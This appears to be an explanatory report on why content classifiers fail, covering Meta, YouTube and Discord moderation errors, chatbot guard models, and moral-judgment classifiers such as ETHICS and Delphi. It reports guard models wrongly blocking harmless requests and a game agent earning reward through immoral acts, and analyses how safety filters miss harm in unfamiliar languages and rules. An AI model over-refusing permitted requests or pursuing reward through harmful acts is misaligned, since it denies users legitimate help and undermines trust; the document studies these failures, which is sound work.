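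An appeal decided by the same classifier will usually repeat its mistake. If a classifier wrongly rates a harmless post as 95% likely to violate the rules, checking that score again adds no new evidence. A human reviewer, or a second classifier that makes different mistakes, could correct the error.

The Oversight Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made matters worse. But if the classifier really was highly confident, it might have removed the video at the old threshold too. The system's design was another cause. Meta allowed some graphic content shared to condemn violence, but its automated system apparently could not put a warning screen on it.

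Meta partly reduced the harm from these errors by withholding the usual strike when it removed a video for matching one in a bank of banned material. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient, since Meta still removed the posts. Meta had not restored the earlier thresholds by December 11, 2023, more than two months after the attack.

### Complaints and audience figures

*Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) documents 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram removed or suppressed peaceful posts about the conflict. All but one supported Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal system malfunctioned. Human Rights Watch, which published the report, had publicly asked people to send in cases, so the sample cannot show how common wrongful removals were or how they were divided between the two sides. Most of the posts were in English, so they are also weak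 evidence about the Arabic classifiers.

The BBC found that comments, reactions and shares on Facebook fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian news outlets in the year after the October 7 attacks. They rose by 37% for 20 Israeli outlets and by nearly 100% for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere. A general problem with Arabic would probably have hurt those Arabic-language outlets too.

Several explanations remain. Meta may have reduced the visibility of Palestinian pages, or its rules on Hamas may have affected them more often. Meta suggested that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement. Communications blackouts in Gaza also cut off part of the Palestinian outlets' audience. Data on how often Facebook showed each post, by reader location, would help separate these explanations.

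### Hindi, Bengali and other languages

The Hebrew gap had precedents in South Asia. According to internal documents described in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), anti-Muslim hate speech in India went unflagged because Facebook lacked moderators and automated filters for Hindi and Bengali. New America's *Meta's Missteps* describes a 2021 internal slide that attributed the much lower effectiveness of most of the company's safety systems outside the United States to missing classifiers and too little human support. The documents named Ethiopia as one of the countries most at risk.

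More recent reports suggest that language remains a weakness. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Employees see cases that outsiders do not, but their accounts include no error rates or breakdown by language. Public hate speech detectors also did poorly in Arabic on the HateDay sample, although that does not show how well Meta's own classifiers work.

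### YouTube in spring 2020

When the Covid-19 pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home, the company let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. YouTube said it expected this to cause more wrongful removals but preferred that to leaving more harmful videos online.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
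| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | about 50% |

Users appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled in the second. This suggests that wrongful removals grew faster than removals overall. The error rate in the second quarter was at least 1.4%, the share of removed videos that were reinstated, because some people never appeal. It was probably far lower than the 50% success rate of appeals, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

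The increase would probably have occurred even if people had kept uploading the same kinds of video, because YouTube had removed a check that used to catch the classifiers' mistakes. The pandemic also brought new topics and words, so some covariate shift is likely, but the totals cannot show how much. In *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2020) argued that such automation should be temporary, open to scrutiny and easy to appeal.

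### Discord's grid images

In July 2026 the chat platform Discord admitted it had wrongly banned thousands of users for posting harmless images, many of them grids like chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, puts the number at about 8,200. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Discord's system compares uploads with known harmful material, and staff are supposed to check each match before anyone loses an account. Discord said a bug had kept human review from clearing these users, and it has since restored their accounts.

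The system matched harmless grids with harmful images, and the human check failed to stop the bans. The failed check was a pipeline fault, meaning a failure in the steps around the classifier or matching system.

The first was more likely caused by a change in the software or in the list of known material than by distribution shift. It could be distribution shift if the system had met a kind of image that its developers never tested. But people were posting chessboards and Minecraft screenshots long before May 2026, so a change in users' images is unlikely to explain errors that began then. Discord could settle this by running the same images through the version it used in April.

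### Meta's account bans in 2026

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts break its rules and in handling appeals. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that the company planned to shift more review from people to language models by the end of the year. In July, The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) covered users who said the technology had deleted their accounts by mistake and who then had to rely on AI to recover them.

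*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several of the cases. Meta banned the accounts of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, over alleged fraud and rejected her appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, had her accounts taken over by hackers and then banned over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have been right about the content, and the mistake was blaming Rodney for it. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

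Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, so these cases are not evidence against the new ones. It also said that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Moving a threshold normally reduces either wrongful removals or missed violations while increasing the other. If Meta's two figures refer to these two errors on the same test data, the new systems are better than its reviewers at telling violating content from permitted content.

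But the average error rate can fall while some users get worse results. Suppose human reviewers make 450 mistakes in 9,000 decisions about content in widely spoken languages and 50 in 1,000 decisions about content in other languages. An AI system that made 335 mistakes in the first group and 100 in the second would make 13% fewer overall, but twice as many in the other languages. The total number of mistakes can also rise if the system makes more decisions. With 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 50% more decisions, the total would rise by about 30%.

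The complaints continued in the autumn. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. That explanation could cover a shift in political language, a badly chosen threshold or a software bug, and each needs a different fix.

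### What outsiders would need to see

To find the cause of a wrongful removal, an auditor needs the post, its score, the threshold and content rules in force, the classifier version, and a record of whether a person reviewed the decision. Users rarely learn even which post was involved. Notebookcheck notes that Meta never told Hanson which post had broken its rules.

An auditor who had these records for a random sample of posts could test the possible causes separately:

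| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each decision with the score and the required steps | The system acted below the threshold or skipped a review | Pipeline fault |
| Apply the old threshold to the same scores | The extra wrongful removals disappear | Threshold choice |
| Have native speakers label posts in each dialect and compare the AUC | The AUC is lower for one dialect | Covariate shift or biased training labels |
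| Relabel old posts under the current rules | Many labels change | Concept shift |
| Compare the share of violations before and after | The share changes but the AUC does not | Prevalence shift |

The AUC is useful here because it does not depend on the threshold or the prevalence of violations. A lower AUC for one dialect may still reflect posts that are harder for everyone to judge. Measuring agreement among the native speakers would help the auditor check this. To separate covariate shift from biased labels, the auditor would also need to have some training posts relabelled.

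The sample must include posts that the platform left up, or the auditor cannot measure missed violations. If 1% of all posts break the rules and the platform misses 30% of those, a random sample of 10,000 posts would contain only about 30 missed violations. Sampling more heavily from posts with middling classifier scores would find more, but the auditor would have to correct for the uneven sampling. Measuring wrongful removals requires fewer posts. With 1,000 randomly chosen removals in each dialect, the auditor could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points.

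Platforms have good reasons not to publish private messages or the exact scores that would help people evade a filter, but they could give auditors confidential access and publish the resulting error rates by language and dialect. BSR had access to some of Meta's internal data, so confidentiality need not prevent an outside review. In 2023, Human Rights Watch asked Meta to disclose the error rates of the classifiers it uses on content about Palestine, but Meta's final update on the BSR recommendations, published two years later, does not include them.

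## Guard models: chatbot filters under new languages and new rules

Guard models face covariate shift because chatbot users write in languages the models' developers didn't plan for, and concept shift because operators differ on what a chatbot should refuse.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A typical guard model receives a prompt containing a list of harm categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's request or the chatbot's response. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it usually names a category.

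An operator who wants a probability can calculate one, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Before writing a word, a language model gives every possible word a raw score. If u is the score of "unsafe" and s the score of "safe", then

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s) = sigmoid(u − s)

Here the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula converts the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe" into a probability, which the operator compares with a threshold.

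*PL-Guard* (2025) describes Meta's Llama Guard as judging text by a fixed list of 14 harm categories and supporting eight languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a more flexible system that lets the operator select categories and a threshold for each request, although selecting a category does not change its definition.

Other guard models take the operator's own rules as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two of these, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer writes the rules in plain language, and the model reasons about how they apply before giving a label. A gaming forum could use this to ban posts about cheating, which no standard list covers.

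### Translated and mixed text

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. About three-quarters were machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. The team also tested various guard models on OpenAI's moderation test set, in English and in machine translation. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

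| Guard model | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| PolyGuard (7 billion parameters) | 74.4% | 69.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.4% | 68.1% |
| MD-Judge | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| DuoGuard | 70.9% | 49.4% |

This is close to pure covariate shift, because the texts have the same meaning and the same labels in both columns. MD-Judge had the highest English score in the table but scored 18 points lower on the translated texts, so an English test would have been a poor guide to which model to use in other languages.

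PolyGuard's advantage was much larger on the team's own benchmark, where it scored 87.1% on harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0%. But that benchmark is a translation of WildGuardMix's test set, and PolyGuard was trained on translations of WildGuardMix's training set. A version trained only on the real conversations scored 64.7% on the benchmark, while one trained only on the translations scored 85.0%. On a collection of other multilingual tests, both versions scored 74.6%. Much of PolyGuard's high score on the team's benchmark therefore came from the match between training and test data.

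Mixing languages within a text lowered scores less than translating all of it. On another test set, PolyGuard scored 87.9% in English, 83.0% in translation and 85.1% on mixed text. It may have done better on mixed text than on translations because the mixed text kept some English words. But researchers produced these mixtures artificially, and people who mix languages every day also use local slang.

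### Singlish

Singlish combines English with words and grammar from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (2024) introduced a moderation classifier of the same name for Singapore and lists comments on which that classifier and others disagreed. One comment called people "CECA dogs". CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and some Singaporeans use the name as an insult for Indian migrants. LionGuard detected the hate, but Llama Guard, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service missed it. LionGuard missed a comment in fairly standard English that called Malaysian residents "leeches", which Llama Guard and OpenAI's service caught.

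Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *LionGuard 2*, a successor that the Singapore government now uses. They trained a small classifier on 26,207 texts, most of them comments from local forums. To label the texts, they chose the three language models whose judgments agreed best with those of six people. The table shows F1 scores on two languages from a Singaporean benchmark and on OpenAI's English test set.

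| Classifier | Singlish | Tamil | OpenAI's English set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 66.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.2% | 47.3% | 82.2% |
| Google's Model Armor | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.8% |

The Singlish gap reflects differences in how harm is defined as well as differences in language, because the benchmark uses the same harm categories as LionGuard 2. LionGuard 2 came last of the four on OpenAI's test set, which uses different categories.

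Llama Guard had the capacity to classify Singlish well, despite its low score. When Tan and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 31,000 Singlish sentences in a pilot test, it reached 89.8%. In a separate comparison, their own design averaged 80.3% when they trained it only on local comments and 45.3% when they used only public English datasets. Performance on Tamil remained weak because the team had little Tamil text, and adding machine-translated comments made the results worse.

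### Harms missing from the training data

A guard model may also encounter kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guard model trained without examples from four of the 14 risk topics in WildGuardMix. It did about as well on three of the missing topics as a model trained on all 14, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. A likely reason is that many harmful requests share features such as violent words, while a request for the full text of a novel looks like an ordinary request for text.

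In tests for *ProGuard* (2025), researchers removed half the categories from the list that a model was given. Two general language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, tended to put unsafe prompts into one of the remaining categories instead of reporting that none fitted. An operator could still block these prompts, but couldn't tell from the category counts that a new kind of harm had appeared.

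### Confidence on unfamiliar text

An operator who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers needs the guard model to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. If a model is 95% confident in a group of verdicts and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 25 points.

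Liu and colleagues measured this for nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4 points for requests and 11.4 for responses. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The error also depended heavily on where the text came from. For WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, it was 5.0 points on one set of requests and 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation set.

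The team then compared responses from ten chatbots. Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5 points on Llama 2's responses to 49.4 on Solar's. Llama Guard was trained on responses from Llama models, so unfamiliar writing may explain the gap. But its F1 score was also lowest on Llama 2's responses (44.4%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that it judged familiar text better. Llama 2 may have refused most of the requests, leaving many easy safe responses and few harmful ones. All the requests came from attempts to defeat chatbots' safety training, so the figures may not apply to ordinary conversations.

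Temperature scaling, a standard repair, divides the score difference by a constant T:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid((u − s) / T)

With T = 2, a lead of three points gives a confidence of 82% instead of 95%, but the predicted label stays the same. Liu and colleagues chose T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine models, usually by less than four points, and rose for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

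More recent guard models have the same weakness. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on formats and rules that differed from their training data, such as logs of an AI agent using software tools. Every public guard model tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of three benchmarks.

To fix this, the team rewrote 1,000 examples, each as a conversation and as logs from one or several AI agents. They trained a small Qwen3Guard model to give all versions of an example the same label, with a penalty when its confidence on one version exceeded the average probability it gave the correct label on the others. Across the three benchmarks, calibration error fell by 35 points on average and F1 rose by 45, while F1 on ordinary requests and responses hardly changed. The training data included agent logs, though not in the benchmark's format, so part of the gain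 probably comes from having seen agent logs at all.

### False alarms on harmless requests

A guard model that relies on alarming words will block people who ask how to "kill" a frozen program. XSTest, a test set by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains many harmless requests like this. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, trained on WildGuardMix, wrongly flagged 4.8% of them.

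Llama Guard did well on a similar test in *HE-Guardrail* (2026). It flagged 22 of 1,000 harmless prompts (2.2%) from OR-Bench, which are designed to provoke false alarms, and 11 of 805 ordinary prompts (1.4%). The difference is small enough to be chance. Even at the lower rate, Llama Guard would block about 14,000 of every million harmless requests.

Other guard models are much more restrictive. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models blocked safe text at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe text.

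Two small experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest what causes false alarms. The original Llama Guard gave a 75.5% probability of being safe to a user message that was just a blank space, but only 18.2% to the single word "unsafe". When Llama Guard 3 classified a blank response, the average probability that the response was safe was 62.9% if the user's request had been harmless and 16.4% if it had been harmful. The model was partly classifying the request instead of the response, and a guard model that does this may flag a chatbot's polite refusal.

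### Whether written rules solve concept shift

A guard model with fixed categories learns P(y|x), which becomes outdated when the operator changes its definition of harm. A model that takes written rules as input estimates P(y|x,r), where r is the text of the rules, so the operator can change r without retraining. But rules unlike those seen in training are a covariate shift, so this design is an improvement only if the model can apply unfamiliar rules.

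Language models do respond to changes in the rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five general models to judge records of AI agents' actions under a strict set of rules and then a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, the correct direction when rules become more lenient.

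The team also rewrote the rules without changing their meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. The paper's figures show that the models react much more strongly to real changes in the rules than to cosmetic ones, although the paper concludes that they react about equally to both. Rewording had no effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable model tested, beyond the random variation between runs, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

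Small specialised guard models are less reliable. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow written rules. Reordering the rules lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. For conversations that broke a rule, the team then deleted that rule, which should have made the conversations safe. DynaGuard changed its verdict to safe only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for a general model half its size and 82% for a version of that model that reasons first. DynaGuard seems to have relied on a learned standard of harm rather than the written rules.

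Longer and more complicated rules cause further errors. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three sets of rules for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule the conversation broke. The simplest sets each had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated everything in invented concepts that no model could have seen. The table shows how often the models' lists were exactly right.

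| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, all rules at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, all rules at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

An exact match is a demanding standard. If errors on different rules were independent, a score of 38.6% would mean judging about 94% of individual rules correctly, and 2.0% would mean about 87%. Language models wrote the conversations, rules and labels, so some labels may be wrong. If 3% were, even a perfect guard model would match the full list in about 61% of the simplest cases.

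The gain from checking one rule at a time is more informative, because the labels are the same. It suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most rules individually but fails to account for how they interact. An operator could check rules separately, but would have to attach the relevant exceptions to each rule and run the model dozens of times per conversation.

Written rules also don't help a model understand the language it is judging. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn questions written by experts in six African countries into rules and into conversations that followed or broke them. They then machine-translated both into ten African languages. The table shows F1 scores.

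| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |
| PolyGuard | 58.3% | 60.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2% | 44.5% | 37.6% |

If half the conversations broke a rule, flagging every conversation would score 67%, so several of these results are very poor. The English results support using written rules, since many of these rules covered matters outside the fixed categories, such as how to answer a health question in a particular country. But both gpt-oss-safeguard models lost more than 12 points when only the language of the conversation changed. Translating the rules as well lowered their scores further, perhaps partly because the translations contained mistakes. DynaGuard,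 however, did better with translated rules.

OpenAI has published no comparable language test. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests 14 languages, but only on general knowledge questions. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

Written rules don't give a guard model missing context either. To apply an exception for reclaimed slurs, for example, the model still needs information about the speaker, as Perspective did.

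Better training may help with rules that depend only on the text. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that guard models often learn to link certain content with a fixed label, so new rules in the prompt may have little effect. Its developers edited the rules for each training example and recalculated the label, so the same text was labeled safe under some rules and unsafe under others. A model that ignored the rules would get many of these examples wrong.

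OpenAI's rule-reading models are slow, so it uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content those models should assess. This can bring back the old definition of banned content, because the small classifiers learned it in training. If an operator bans something new and the small classifier sends only 60% of it to the larger model, the full system can catch at most 60%, however well the larger model applies the rules. The operator would need to retrain the small classifier too, or send the larger model a random sample of the content the small one doesn't flag.

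## Moral judgment classifiers: ETHICS, Jiminy Cricket and Delphi

A moral judgment classifier reads a description of an action and predicts whether people would call it wrong, whereas a guard model checks whether a text breaks an operator's rules. From 2021, researchers used moral judgment classifiers to steer other programs, so misclassifying a sentence could change what an agent did.

### Everyday scenarios with agreed answers

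Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in English. It has five tasks:

- Justice: is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying that they deserve something?
- Deontology: is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a real duty of someone in this role?
- Virtue ethics: does the character show this trait?
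- Utilitarianism: which of two scenarios is more pleasant? The training formula is the same as for a Bradley–Terry reward model.
- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something that they clearly should not have done?

Later work on steering agents relied mostly on the commonsense task. Crowdworkers wrote about 10,000 short scenarios for it, in pairs with similar wording but different labels. About 11,000 more examples came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The dataset includes a short scenario only if at least four of five other workers agreed on its label, and a Reddit post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it.

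The ETHICS writers lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. When ten workers in India relabelled each short test scenario, their majority vote matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms rather than different values. The figure is weak evidence of moral agreement in general, because the team had avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart with about 78,000 examples, also leaves out cases on which evaluators disagreed.

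### Why scores fell on the hard test set

ETHICS has a normal test set and a hard one. To build the hard set, the team trained small versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on 80% of the candidate examples and measured their loss on the other 20%. They did this five times with different splits and put the examples with the highest average loss in the hard set. This method, called adversarial filtering, removes examples that a model can solve with a superficial cue. The table gives accuracy on the commonsense task, where guessing would score 50%.

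| Model | Normal test set | Hard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

The drop from 90.4% to 63.4% suggests that RoBERTa relied partly on shortcuts, but the filtering itself causes some of the drop. Suppose a small model gets 1,500 of 10,000 examples wrong, and all 1,500 are among the 2,000 that go into the hard set. Its accuracy on that set is 25% simply because the filter selected its mistakes. A larger, related model will share some of those mistakes. GPT-3, which is not closely related to either filtering model and had not been trained on the dataset, lost only seven points.

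As with the filtered tweets, wrong labels tend to survive this kind of filtering. The team describes an extra round of label checking for the normal set but not for the hard one.

The normal score, by contrast, overstates accuracy on an unfiltered sample, because the team removed the hardest examples before drawing the normal set. Judging by the sizes of the published sets, the hard examples made up about 18% of the pool, so RoBERTa's accuracy on an unfiltered sample would be about 85%.

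Small changes in wording show more directly that the models use irrelevant cues. A BERT model gave a 55% probability of wrongdoing to a sentence about advising "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool", but 46% when the name was "Ruth", so a 50% threshold would classify only the "Lauren" version as wrong. A RoBERTa model of pleasantness rated winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000.

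The classifiers were also poor at recognising contested cases. The test included about 1,000 extra Reddit posts that had split the voters, and the best model's uncertainty distinguished these from clear-cut posts with an AUC of only 69%. An operator could not have relied on the classifier's confidence to make it abstain on moral disputes.

### How the score entered an agent's choices

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier trained on ETHICS could restrain an agent in 25 text adventures from the 1980s, where the player types commands such as "open door". The team spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking where a player does something good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. Theft has a severity of 2, for example, and murder 3. An agent's immorality score is the total severity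 of its harmful acts towards others in one episode.

The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

The agent, called CALM, plays in three steps:

1. A language model proposes a list of commands for the current situation.
2. A second network estimates each command's Q-value, which is the future game reward the agent can expect after choosing it.
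3. The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the Q-value.

The team added the classifier between the second and third steps. RoBERTa-large, trained on the commonsense task, received the command as a sentence, such as "I open door.", and returned an immorality score f(a). The adjusted value for action a in context c was

Q′(c,a) = Q(c,a) − 10 if f(a) > 0.39, and Q(c,a) otherwise

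If two commands have equal Q-values, the agent chooses each half the time. Subtracting 10 from one of them effectively bans it by lowering its probability to about 1 in 22,000. The team set the threshold at 0.39 so that the classifier would flag 10% of harmless commands. The classifier received only the command, not the situation, so it could not distinguish a "take lamp" that picked up the player's own lamp from one that stole someone else's.

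### The classifier against the true annotations

For comparison, the team ran the same agent with a perfect judge, which used the game's true annotations to penalise exactly the immoral actions. They also tried other ways of using each judge. The figures below are averages over all 25 games.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, ban above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
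| Classifier, penalty of 10 × f(a) | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, 0.5 subtracted from the game reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| True annotations, ban | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| True annotations, 0.5 subtracted from the game reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier's ban lowered immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, accounted for just over half of the total reduction. Across the other 23 games, average immorality fell by about a quarter, though it rose in three.

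Banning actions by the true annotations lowered immorality by 96%. The classifier therefore achieved about 41% of the reduction that a perfect judge could. Moving from written scenarios to games accounts for at most the other 59%, because the gap has several causes. The classifier was already imperfect on scenarios. Terse commands differ from the stories it was trained on, which is covariate shift. It lacked context that the annotators took into account. The annotators also counted minor harms, such as eavesdropping or killing a small plant, which might not be labeled as clearly wrong in ETHICS.

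The classifier had an AUC of 72.5% at separating immoral from harmless commands proposed along the expert walkthroughs. Training it further on the annotations from some games and testing it on others would show how much of the gap comes from the unfamiliar text. Adding the room description to its input would show how much comes from the missing context.

How the score was applied also mattered. Even with perfect labels, subtracting 0.5 from the game reward left immorality at 1.26, ten times as high as under a ban. An agent has to learn about this penalty by trial and error, and a large enough game reward can outweigh it. The proportional penalty did badly because it also slightly punishes harmless actions. A command the classifier rates at 0.2 loses two points of Q-value, which can be enough to change the agent's choice.

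Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the classifier reduced immoral behaviour without hurting performance, but this holds only for agents that finish less than 4% of a game. The expert walkthroughs, which contain few unnecessary immoral acts, still had an average immorality of 14.12, so finishing these games seems to require some immoral acts. A stronger player would face more conflicts between making progress and avoiding immoral acts. It would also be better at finding immoral acts that earn reward and that the classifier fails to flag. This problem grows when developers train a language model against a reward model.

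### Delphi

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, was a much larger moral classifier that anyone could query online. It answered free-form descriptions with short verdicts. It labeled "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong.

To train Delphi, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined four existing datasets, including the short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS, into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). Most of the crowdworkers behind these judgments were educated white Americans. The team then used the collection to train an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already learned to answer commonsense questions.

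On 1,000 unseen examples from the Norm Bank, crowdworkers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's answers. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them. Without examples in their prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%.

Delphi had learned the Norm Bank's conventions and the other models had not, so these results do not establish Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that general training does not give a language model a full ability to predict moral judgments. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,700 examples. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 might have gained from them too.

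GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to current models. The 2026 tests of how wording affects GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not use moral scenarios like those in ETHICS. To compare current models with Delphi fairly, a researcher would give them a few labelled examples and include pairs of scenarios that differ only in an irrelevant detail.

### What visitors found

Delphi went online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report that it received more than four million queries from the public. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. It also called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable",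 according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* Within days the website added a disclaimer, and later terms that visitors had to accept.

Visitors were looking for bad answers, so these examples can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that Delphi's score of 92.8% on held-out data was a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of questions. Hardly anyone describing everyday situations would add "if it creates jobs" to an atrocity. Delphi had learned that a good purpose can excuse an action, as with the bear and the child, but it sometimes applied this pattern to actions that no purpose could excuse.

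The Delphi team later tested for one kind of bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements. The rate was highest, at 6.1%, for groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the original errors may have been descriptions of how the world is rather than denials of anyone's rights.

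To repair the model, the team selected about 78,000 of the visitors' queries, many about gender, race or other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the model's answers. Training on the corrected answers lowered the rejection rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. As with OpenAI's moderation classifier, examples from actual use filled gaps in the original data.

### Moral language on Twitter and Reddit

Related classifiers detect which moral concerns a text expresses, not whether anyone acted wrongly. Most follow Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory whose original five categories are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Social scientists use these classifiers to study moral language across large numbers of posts, so the classifiers need to work on more than one platform.

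In 2022 Enrico Liscio and others studied how well these classifiers transfer between domains. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that those domains were seven topics within one Twitter dataset, a smaller shift than moving to another platform. It tested its own classifier on other kinds of text, including 115 short vignettes written by psychologists and 320 arguments from debate websites. Based on the results, the paper recommends using the classifier in new studies without retraining.

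*Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that models trained on tweets lost much of their recall and F1 score on Reddit, while their precision held up better. The paper attributes this to tweets being short and expressing moral views densely and explicitly, whereas Reddit comments are longer and more varied. If so, a model trained on tweets would still recognise blunt moral language on Reddit but miss the rest. A researcher who used it to compare the platforms might wrongly conclude that Reddit users moralise less.

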